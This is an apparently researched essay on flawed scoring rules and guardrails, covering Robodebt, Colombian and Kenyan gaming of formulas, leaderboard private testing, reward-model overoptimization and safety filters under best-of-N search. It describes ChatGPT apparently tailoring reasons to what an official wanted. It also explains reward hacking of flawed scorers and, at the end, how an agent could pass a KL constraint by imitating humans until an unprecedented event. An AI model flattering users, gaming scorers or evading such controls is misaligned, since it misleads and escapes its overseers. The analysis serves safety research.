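Australia's Robodebt scheme left people worse off than if the government had done nothing. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The law tied those benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system compared the two sets of figures and asked the person to account for any difference. Without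 a satisfactory answer, it averaged the tax office's figure over the period and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $6,500. She then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, so the system calculates a debt of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she drew no benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel.

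Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. Exploitation by recipients doesn't explain these figures, since the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule. The Commission concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

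Robodebt shows a limit of the reassuring argument about guardrails. A gap in a guardrail's definition of harm mostly lets through harm that would have happened anyway. Robodebt's definition triggered demands for money, so its false alarms created new harm, and the system acted on them without anyone searching for them. A predictor with no goals could do similar damage if a wrong verdict stopped somebody's medicine or froze a bank account. The argument therefore holds only where a false alarm does little harm.

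### Scale, repetition and delay

The total harm from a wrong definition is roughly the number of decisions a year, times the share that are wrong, times the harm each wrong decision does, times the years until somebody stops it. An optimizer that exploits the definition mainly increases the share of wrong decisions or the harm each one does. An institution can increase the number of decisions or the years they continue without any search, and the total grows just as fast, as with the million unselected cleaning plans.

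Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing the ones with the strongest signs of overpayment. The new scheme planned 866,857 reviews covering three years of income, or about 289,000 for each year. At a constant error rate, that increase produces about 14 times as many wrong decisions, the same effect as a search that raises the share of wrong decisions from 5 to 72 percent without adding files. The error rate probably rose too, because the additional files were less likely to contain a real overpayment and officers no longer checked most of them.

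Systematic errors also repeatedly affect the same people. If a score missed a random 10 percent of needy patients each year, a particular patient would have a one in 100,000 chance of being missed five years in a row. If the error comes from a lasting trait, such as living far from a clinic, the score can miss the same 10 percent every year. Robodebt's errors were similarly concentrated among people with irregular work.

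Both errors lasted because the usual checks couldn't detect them. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a model could do well in the comparison while ranking patients badly by need. Robodebt counted a failure to respond against the recipient. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many of the others may never have seen the letters, which went to addresses up to several years old. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, which saved staff time but also cut off reports that the debts were wrong.

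The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office overseeing government lawyers had also failed to hinder the scheme. It recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit such decisions. Either measure could have shortened the delay, because a single worked example is enough to show what is wrong with averaging.

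### Whether the institution was the optimizer

A government that chooses policies for their forecast savings is an optimizer in the broad sense, since it selects options by a score. By that definition, Robodebt is not a clean case of harm without an optimizer. In its 2015 budget, the government forecast that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the new income checks. The Royal Commission described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

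The news site Region quotes the Commission's finding that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging, which was the scheme's flaw. The forecast also depended on reducing contact with staff. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary, and it didn't mention averaging. The government twice extended the scheme to further years of income.

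It is less clear how deliberate this was. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, with far more documents and testimony, the Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The later finding deserves more weight, but it is about hiding a flaw rather than searching for one. The Commission's overview doesn't describe officials trying many definitions of debt and keeping the one that raised the most money. Averaging was an old method that officers had used in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

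Robodebt also failed by the government's own measure. It delivered A$406 million of a planned A$4.7 billion in savings, according to AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The Commission put the total cost at A$971 million and the net loss at about A$565 million, figures a minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. An institution good at optimizing for money would have stopped much earlier. The budget process seems to have rewarded forecast savings, which are themselves a proxy for actual savings, and the actual result took years to appear.

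The pressure for savings thus mostly made the scheme larger and kept it going, with little sign that it guided a search for loopholes. The health algorithm is a clearer case of harm without exploitation. Cost was a natural label because the care programs were partly meant to cut costs. But nonprofit hospitals and academic groups made the same choice, and the manufacturer helped to correct it once researchers had shown the problem. Convention and convenient data explain the choice better than pressure to save money does. The hospital's selection of the top 3 percent of scores decided who lost a place, but the gap in illness already existed among patients with much lower scores.

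If every institution with a target counts as an optimizer, Robodebt is no longer a counterexample to the claim that misspecification is less dangerous without an optimizer. But the claim would then apply to few real uses of a predictor, because most organizations that buy one have a budget to meet.

In a more recent case, officials used a current AI system, ChatGPT, and were openly searching for grants related to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how the US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. An official from the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House body set up that year, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define DEI and didn't know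 how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

The court record is detailed, but it provides weaker evidence about wrong definitions than the other two cases. The official wanted more grants to terminate, so he asked ChatGPT about grants that the agency's own staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He and a colleague also told the agency that they would cut grants merely for not fitting the new administration's priorities. When the agency's acting chairman asked them to spare projects for which ChatGPT's explanation showed no link to DEI, they refused. A precise definition might therefore have saved few grants. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to suit what it inferred the official wanted, a fault that a goal-free predictor should not have. The case mainly illustrates question choice, because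 the user wanted a particular answer and asked a question vague enough to produce it.

### What limited the damage

The health algorithm and Robodebt also give some support to the view that misspecification is less dangerous when no optimizer exploits it. Apart from penalties, a debt for overpaid benefits can't exceed the benefits a person received. The hospital's score could misdirect only as many places as the program had. Neither formula learned which people it could hurt most, so millions of decisions did not uncover the kind of rare, much worse failure that a capable search might have found.

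The damage was also measurable, because the errors followed a fixed pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the health of patients with equal scores, and the manufacturer found the same bias in its own national data. The Australian government could work out which debts were based only on averaging. If people had been adapting to the scores, the errors would have shifted, and old data would have been a poorer guide.

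Much of the damage could also be repaired. Changing the health algorithm's label removed most of its measured bias without a new training method. The Australian government promised to withdraw the averaged debts and refund the A$751 million. It had repaid A$708 million by the time of the settlement, in which it agreed to pay another A$112 million. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that McMahon's ruling permanently barred the US government from enforcing the grant terminations.

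However, repair came late and was incomplete. Refunds in 2021 couldn't undo years of anxiety, and patients who missed extra care in 2014 can't receive it retroactively. Several people told the Australian court that they had contemplated suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt that she said he did not owe. The Australian repair also relied on lawyers who took the case without a guarantee of payment. Harm from a fixed formula is easier to undo than harm from an adaptive search, but somebody still has to find it and have the power to stop it.

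### How common such harm is

Neither case shows how often wrong definitions do harm when nobody exploits them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings on the health algorithm come from one product at one academic medical center. The manufacturer's national analysis partly addresses this limitation, but only for its own product. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, researchers have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models already in use lead to biased results.

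Well-documented cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Robodebt led to a class action and a royal commission because it hurt hundreds of thousands of people who could compare their letters with their payslips. Flawed scores that do little damage seldom attract an inquiry, so the known cases tend to overstate the typical harm. But a patient whom an algorithm ranks too low receives no letter, so some serious harm probably never comes to light. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

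The two cases also don't show how much worse the same definitions would have been if people had deliberately exploited them, because neither had a comparison group in which people were trying to. A better estimate of the baseline would require taking a random sample of scoring systems in use and comparing each one with outcomes that its score leaves out. Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison, for one algorithm, only because they had its predictions, its training label and its patients' medical records.

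## Field data on people adapting to scoring rules

Colombia's poverty score nearly provides the comparison that the health algorithm and Robodebt lacked. The government used the same formula for almost a decade, but local officials learned it only partway through, so comparing scores from before and after that point shows how people used the knowledge. A Kenyan experiment and a website that ranks AI models provide further evidence. None of these scoring systems pursued a goal, and all the pressure on them came from people who wanted a better score.

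### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began interviewing households in its poorer neighborhoods to decide who should receive social benefits. A formula turned each family's answers about its housing, utilities, schooling and members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In cities, families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered the answers.

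Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. If nobody tampers with the scores, about as many families should land just above the eligibility cutoff of 47 as just below it, and this was the case until 1997. Sometime after July of that year, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, far fewer families scored just above the cutoff than just below it.

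The estimated size of this drop was between 0.02 and 0.08 in each of the four years up to 1997, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. By this measure, manipulation reached about half its peak in the first full year after officials learned the formula.

Colombia's 1999 recession wouldn't have made families' scores cluster on one side of an administrative cutoff, though it could have made more families poor. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no drop at 47.

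Most recorded scores match what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever tampered with the data usually changed the answers rather than the score. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods in a single day. It recorded a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. About 97 percent of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

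They attribute much of the cheating to local politicians who wanted votes in return for benefits, although they don't rule out lies by families or interviewers. The drop at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. This association was modest and rests on 132 observations.

By their rough estimate, officials changed the scores of about three million people, a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been in real need, since officials lowered scores rather than raising them. But the budget was limited, so money spent on them was unavailable to families who qualified honestly.

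Even before they knew the formula, politicians were using the system for their own ends by choosing whom to interview and when. Many people at first believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around the elections of the mid-1990s. This was legal, and the answers may well have been honest. A manager who can't influence a predictor's answers can similarly serve her own ends by choosing what to ask it.

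### A payment formula in Kenya

Colombian officials all learned the formula at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of that knowledge from the effects of everything else that changed. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, avoided this problem by randomizing who saw a formula. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, including how often they called and texted. Some Kenyan lenders use similar data to decide who gets a small loan, and at the time about 27 percent of the country's adults owed money on such a loan.

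In the main part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week, then worth about $10, for using their phones like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. A formula set the payment. The standard one for income started at about $3, added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted about 0.4 cents for each outgoing text and added a tiny amount for each incoming text. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what any pattern of phone use would earn (Björkegren et al., 2026, appendix).

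People who knew only the target mostly guessed wrong about what would pay. Across all targets, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction when the formula was secret, compared with 75.4 percent when people could see it. Participants who saw an income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts a week, though both estimates are imprecise. Those changes would have earned them about 15 cents under the standard formula.

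The researchers also tested a formula designed to anticipate this behavior. To build it, they first paid people to change one behavior at a time, such as by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. In their model, changing a behavior by an amount *d* costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is higher for behaviors that are harder to change. If the formula pays β for each unit, the person gains β*d* − ½*cd*², which is highest when *d* = β/*c*. For outgoing texts, β was −0.395 cents and *c* was 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts. For outgoing calls, β was 0.625 cents and *c* was 0.48, so the predicted change is only about one extra call.

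Gaming the formula is about twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of ability as for one at the 10th, so the formula can't separate skill at gaming from income. If everyone changed by the same amount, the researchers could subtract that amount, as the company could by raising its pass mark for suppliers.

Let *y* be the payment a person ought to get and *x* the person's ordinary behavior. The standard method chooses α and β to minimize the average of (*y* − α − β*x*)². The robust method replaces *x* with *x* + β/*c*, the behavior the formula would provoke, where *c* measures how hard the behavior is to change. This reduces the weight on behaviors that are easy to fake. The robust formula for income subtracted only about 0.1 cents for each outgoing text and ignored incoming texts.

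The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment across all targets (the square root of the average squared error). The last column gives the error the researchers' model had predicted for a disclosed formula.

| Formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Predicted error when disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

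Disclosure therefore raised the standard formula's error by 23 percent. When the robust formula was disclosed, its error was only 9.3 percent above that of the secret standard formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis of three targets, reported figures of 23 and about 8 percent. The robust formula's advantage is clear across all the targets together, but for income alone it is too small to distinguish from chance.

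Participants did much less damage to the standard formula than the model predicted. Perhaps a few extra cents weren't worth the trouble, or a week was too short to change a habit. Either explanation supports the view that ordinary people search slowly and without much determination.

Even so, a weak formula has little accuracy to lose. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in participants' income or intelligence. Paying everyone the average amount would have raised the researchers' error on those two targets by less than 2 percent. If gaming raises the error of such a formula by more than that, paying everyone the average would be more accurate.

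Secrecy worked well in the experiment, but participants had little chance to probe the formula. Lenders face more persistent people. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He worked out the undisclosed rules, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

People may also react to a question without knowing how anyone will use the answer. In an Indonesian study that Björkegren and colleagues describe, officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census used to target aid. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16 percent, apparently to seem less wealthy.

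### Private tests on a leaderboard

Companies that build AI models have far more at stake than the Kenyan participants. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by these ratings.

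Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

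Part of the benefit of testing many versions is luck, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is typical of the scores in this dispute. Each score would then have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores, which would be the published model's, would on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 percent of votes instead of 50. That effect is small, but it could move a model several places up a crowded ranking.

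In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's organizers estimate a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say that it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. They object that a larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation. They also say that their policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as the site has capacity for.

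The organizers are probably right about luck. Their 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5 points per score, which is plausible when each version receives more votes. If the published model receives as many new votes as it had before, the part of its score due to luck halves.

But fresh votes can't correct a difference between what visitors vote for and what makes a model good, just as more data can't fix the flawed proxy in the hospital's cost forecasts. If visitors prefer long and flattering answers, the highest-scoring of 27 versions may be the one that flatters most, and it will keep winning after its release.

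Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that developers can fit their models specifically to the Arena. Testing models there gives developers access to visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

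LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judging the answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the real Arena. That is a fair reason to doubt that the gain would be as large there. The experiment still suggests that a developer can learn a good deal about what a test rewards by seeing the kind of questions it contains. It doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to other uses, or that Meta's 27 versions differed mainly in their appeal to voters.

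### Knowledge, rewards and number of tries

| People | What they knew | What they could gain | Tries | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombian officials | The formula, after July 1997 | Votes | No clear limit | New questionnaire and secret formula |
| Kenyans with a secret formula | The target | Up to $10 a week | A week at a time, with little feedback | Formula that anticipates gaming, with little effect |
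| Kenyans with a disclosed formula | The formula | Up to $10 a week | Unlimited on the sliders | Formula that anticipates gaming |
| AI developers | How votes become ratings | Publicity and investment | Up to 27 versions in a month | Fresh votes, with some scores marked provisional |

Knowing the formula seems to have mattered more than the number of tries. If one option in 10,000 is a loophole, 27 random tries have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. But an official who knows which answers produce a score of 31 can use them 45,000 times without searching. The earlier calculations with *N* random drafts therefore understate the danger from anyone who understands the definition.

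A guardrail's harm definition may be hard to keep secret, because the people who must comply with it will want to know what it forbids. They can also learn something about it from each verdict. Users who can submit plans freely are somewhere between the Kenyans with the sliders and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. They have more opportunity to learn than the participants who knew only the target and received one payment at the end of the week.

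The same reasoning applies to people who write for AI graders or recruiters. A job applicant may have only one chance to apply, but if she suspects the employer uses a common chatbot to rank applications, she can ask that chatbot to grade 50 drafts first. How much this helps her depends on how closely her chatbot's grades match the employer's and on whether the qualities that raise the grade also make her better at the job.

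Rewards also matter, though the three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rewards. Kenyan participants changed their behavior for a few cents. Politicians in closer races seem to have cheated more, and the largest AI companies ran the most private tests. But larger companies develop more models, so they would probably test more versions even if a high rating were worth little.

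The drop at the cutoff appeared in Colombia in 1998, but the government did not replace the questionnaire and formula until 2003. That year it also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. It kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study which found that people manipulated the new system too, so secrecy was at best a partial remedy.

Updating a formula regularly may not help either. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a decision-maker who refitted the standard formula after each round of gaming kept switching between two formulas. Each fit the latest data well, then failed as soon as people responded to it. The average squared error in use never fell below about 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust formula. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the size of the difference means little. But the simulation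 shows why good results on past data don't prove that a repair has worked.

The robust formula did better because the researchers knew what people could fake and how hard it was. They learned this from an expensive experiment, although a survey of 177 people with varied expertise gave costs that correlated fairly well with the measured ones. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, likewise derive a manipulation-proof method for cases where the cost of manipulation is known. (The second author is the economist after whom the law is named.)

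This kind of repair is harder when a definition of harm leaves something out. The Kenyan researchers could shift weight from texts to calls because the app recorded both. If a company counts only deaths within a year, reweighting those deaths will not reveal kidney damage, so somebody would first have to think of measuring it.

A good predictor could still learn to discount false answers like those in Colombia, but the Kenyans actually made the calls that the app recorded.

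### Rare and catastrophic harm

The damage from any one decision was limited in all three cases. A Colombian family with a false score received one family's benefits, a Kenyan participant could earn no more than 1,000 shillings a week, and a lucky AI model gained a few places in a ranking. No amount of searching could have found a loophole that killed thousands, because these scores didn't control anything that dangerous. The data therefore show how often people exploit a rule, but provide almost no evidence about the worst loophole a search might find in other settings.

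Larger samples of the same kind wouldn't help much. The Kenyan results include 2,544 weeks of phone use under disclosed formulas. Even if each week had been an independent opportunity for disaster and no disaster had occurred, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 850 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is far above the one-in-a-billion standard from aviation that Bengio and colleagues cite as a model.

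Widespread cheating is also easier to detect than a rare loophole. Camacho and Conover detected the manipulation because so many families ended up on one side of a known cutoff. A single supplier who slipped a deadly solvent past a guardrail would leave no such pattern, only one more approved plan in the records. Investigators would have to learn of the harm some other way and trace it back to that plan.

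Averages are a poor guide to what the most determined person will do. The fraudster in the Bloomberg report took about 200,000 times the value of the typical Kenyan response to the income formula. He and the participants wanted money, but someone planning a catastrophe would want the outcome the guardrail exists to prevent. Such people are rare and unlikely to volunteer for an experiment.

Tests by hired experts are more informative about determined attackers. Government testers report that experts can still defeat the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that doing so now takes many hours instead of minutes for the best-protected ones. That much work would probably deter most people who want to save a little money or move up a ranking, but it is a much smaller obstacle to someone willing to spend months preparing an attack.

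## Experiments in which AI systems optimize against a fixed scorer

In a laboratory, researchers can keep a flawed scorer fixed and see what happens as they increase the search against it by known amounts. The field data can't show this, because people decided for themselves how hard to try. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran such an experiment with *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

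### The gold score and the KL distance

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements to measure true quality would have been too expensive. They treated this model's rating, which they called the *gold* score, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of those choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a small model rated highly and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

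Each small model was a simple predictor with no goals. It had learned to predict the gold model's choices from a fixed dataset. Training did not reward it for the effects of its ratings, and all the optimization pressure came from outside the model.

The researchers applied that pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers, and the one that the small reward model scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model so that it writes answers that the small reward model scores highly.

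To measure how far either method had moved from the original language model, they used the KL divergence. For each answer that the optimized system gives, one divides its probability under that system by its probability under the original model, and takes the natural logarithm. The KL distance is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two systems behave identically. For best-of-n it equals

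log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Each further unit of distance takes nearly three times as many answers.

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score *R* followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α describes how much the search helps at first, and β describes how much the small model's errors worsen the result later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

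The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values that only illustrate its shape.

| Answers compared | KL distance | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The first row directly tests the claim that misspecification is less dangerous without an optimizer. The scorer is flawed, but there is only one answer to score, so it can't affect which answer is chosen. The gold score in that row is zero because Gao and colleagues subtracted the original model's average from every score, so the zero does not show that the original model did no harm.

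In the example, the later rows are better than the first up to about 24 million answers, so optimizing against a flawed scorer is not always dangerous. Beyond 150 answers, though, the company would do better to search less. "Overoptimization" covers the whole decline after that peak, including the long stretch where the flawed scorer is still far better than none. The gold score always returns to zero at four times the KL distance of its peak on the fitted best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times that distance on the reinforcement-learning curve.

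An average quality score is a poor measure of danger, though, because it can keep rising while a rare, harmful kind of answer becomes more common, if the other answers improve enough to outweigh it.

### What made the scorer sturdier

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size, but for reinforcement learning the researchers could treat α as constant across sizes, so the advantage of larger models came entirely from a smaller β. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

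This fits Bengio and colleagues' hope that a better predictor is also safer, but only for estimation errors. More data could reduce the small models' errors because the training data contained the gold model's preferences, but it can't fill a gap in a definition of harm.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a language model of 6 billion parameters exploited a flawed scorer about as much as one of 1.2 billion, although more capable systems are commonly expected to exploit such flaws more. The larger model gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its rated and gold scores was almost the same. Neither model had any information about the scorer, however, and an agent that can study the scorer might behave quite differently.

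The KL distance also turned out to be a poor yardstick across methods. Reinforcement learning used up far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Penalizing the language model for moving away from the original, a standard precaution, gave no better gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early. (Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings they used.)

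The decline also shows that the small models' errors were not simply independent and normally distributed, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scorer. It measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. The reinforcement-learning curve fit these win rates with about half the typical error of a simple quadratic in the KL distance.

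### Search at the moment of use

Since 2022, developers have relied much more on search after training, in which a finished model drafts many answers to a question and a scorer picks one. Whoever runs the model controls the amount of optimization pressure by choosing how many answers it drafts.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of drafts grew, ordinary best-of-n sampling first got more of the problems right and then fewer. The correct answers don't depend on any model's judgment, so the decline can't be an artifact of using one model's scores as the truth.

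The same paper tests a remedy called caution, which applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming that uncertain ratings are too high. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as the number of drafts grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other remedies, such as combining several scorers or penalizing departures from the original model, and says their success varies. All of these remedies depend on the person running the search wanting the right answer, because a manager who only wants an approval has no reason to install one.

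*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a guardrail. It studies a common arrangement in which a safety filter discards some drafts and a reward model picks the best of the rest. The paper defines *safety hacking* as the case where the winning draft has passed the filter but is unsafe. Nothing in the experiment was trying to get past the filter, although the name suggests intent. The reward model ranked whatever drafts remained, just as an agent told to find the cheapest acceptable plan compares acceptable plans by price.

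The experiment used 714 harmful requests from standard test collections, and a small open model generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, screened the answers. A separate classifier was used to identify which were really unsafe. It corresponds to the gold score and has the same weakness, since it is also a model and can be wrong.

With one draft per request, 9.1 percent of the answers that passed the flawed filter were unsafe. With 256 drafts, ranked by a reward model called Beaver, 13.4 percent were. About two-thirds of the failure rate at 256 drafts was therefore present without selection among drafts. The increase was much smaller than one might expect, given the greater chance of finding a rare loophole among 256 drafts.

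Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the drafts, the filter and the safety verdicts the same. This time the unsafe share fell from 9.1 to 6.8 percent.

This is because a larger search finds safe answers as well as unsafe ones. With a single draft, an unsafe answer that passes the filter is always selected, since there is no alternative. With 256 drafts, only 1.6 percent of cases had no safe answer among those that passed. In all the other failures, a safe answer was available but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher. This happened in 11.7 percent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 percent with Skywork. Presumably a full reply to a harmful request can look more helpful than a refusal, and the two reward models differ in how heavily they penalize harm.

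So the effect of optimization on a flawed filter depends on the optimizer's objective, which is consistent with the earlier mathematics. The company's agent searches for savings, which favors plans without ventilation. If an engineer searched for the plan with the least exposure to solvents, more search could make the same definition of harm safer to use.

Wachi and colleagues also use a toy example to show how severe the problem can become. One draft in 100 is unsafe but passes the filter, and 39 in 100 are safe and pass. The unsafe drafts are worth much less on average, but their ratings vary five times as widely, so they receive the very highest ratings. When the highest-rated passing draft is selected, the chance that it is unsafe rises from 2.3 percent with one draft to 99.96 percent with 8,192. Choosing at random among the passing drafts keeps that chance near its starting level.

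They tested a gentler selection rule, which spreads the choice over many of the drafts that passed instead of always taking the top one. Like the quantilizer, it has a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the number of drafts. When Beaver did the ranking, the rule kept the unsafe share closer to the baseline. With Skywork it did worse than taking the top draft, with an unsafe share of 8.7 percent instead of 6.8. Limiting a search protects against a bad ranking but gives up some of the benefit of a good one.

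All 256 drafts were independent. Wachi and colleagues point out that revising a draft in response to the filter's output may amplify the errors more, but their experiment doesn't measure this.

### Agents held close to a predictor

A predictor can also be used to constrain an agent. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning but penalize its KL divergence from a model that predicts what people would do, hoping to make anything people would never do very unlikely. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this fails for capable agents because the predictor's probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty about what people would do.

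An agent can closely match a good imitation of someone without closely matching the person. Suppose the company's engineers would never disconnect a certain alarm. A predictor based on years of observing them still can't be certain of that, so it assigns disconnection a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that disconnects the alarm with that probability has a KL distance of zero from the predictor but an infinite KL distance from the engineers, because it sometimes does what they would never do.

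The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. One hypothesis is that the engineers behave normally until the first day some unprecedented event happens, and from then on do whatever earns the agent the highest reward. Until that day, this absurd-sounding hypothesis makes the same predictions as the sensible one, so no amount of past data can count against it. An ideal Bayesian predictor gives it less weight only because it takes longer to describe. If the description needs Δ extra bits, its weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ.

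An agent can exploit that remaining weight by imitating the engineers until the event happens and then switching to near-optimal pursuit of its reward. The switch adds at most about Δ bits of KL distance in total over the rest of the agent's life. Suppose Δ is 200 and the developers allow an average of 0.02 bits per action over 10,000 actions. The limit is then 200 bits in total, and the agent can use all of them for the switch. If the reward is misspecified so that near-optimal pursuit of it is disastrous, the KL limit won't prevent the disaster.

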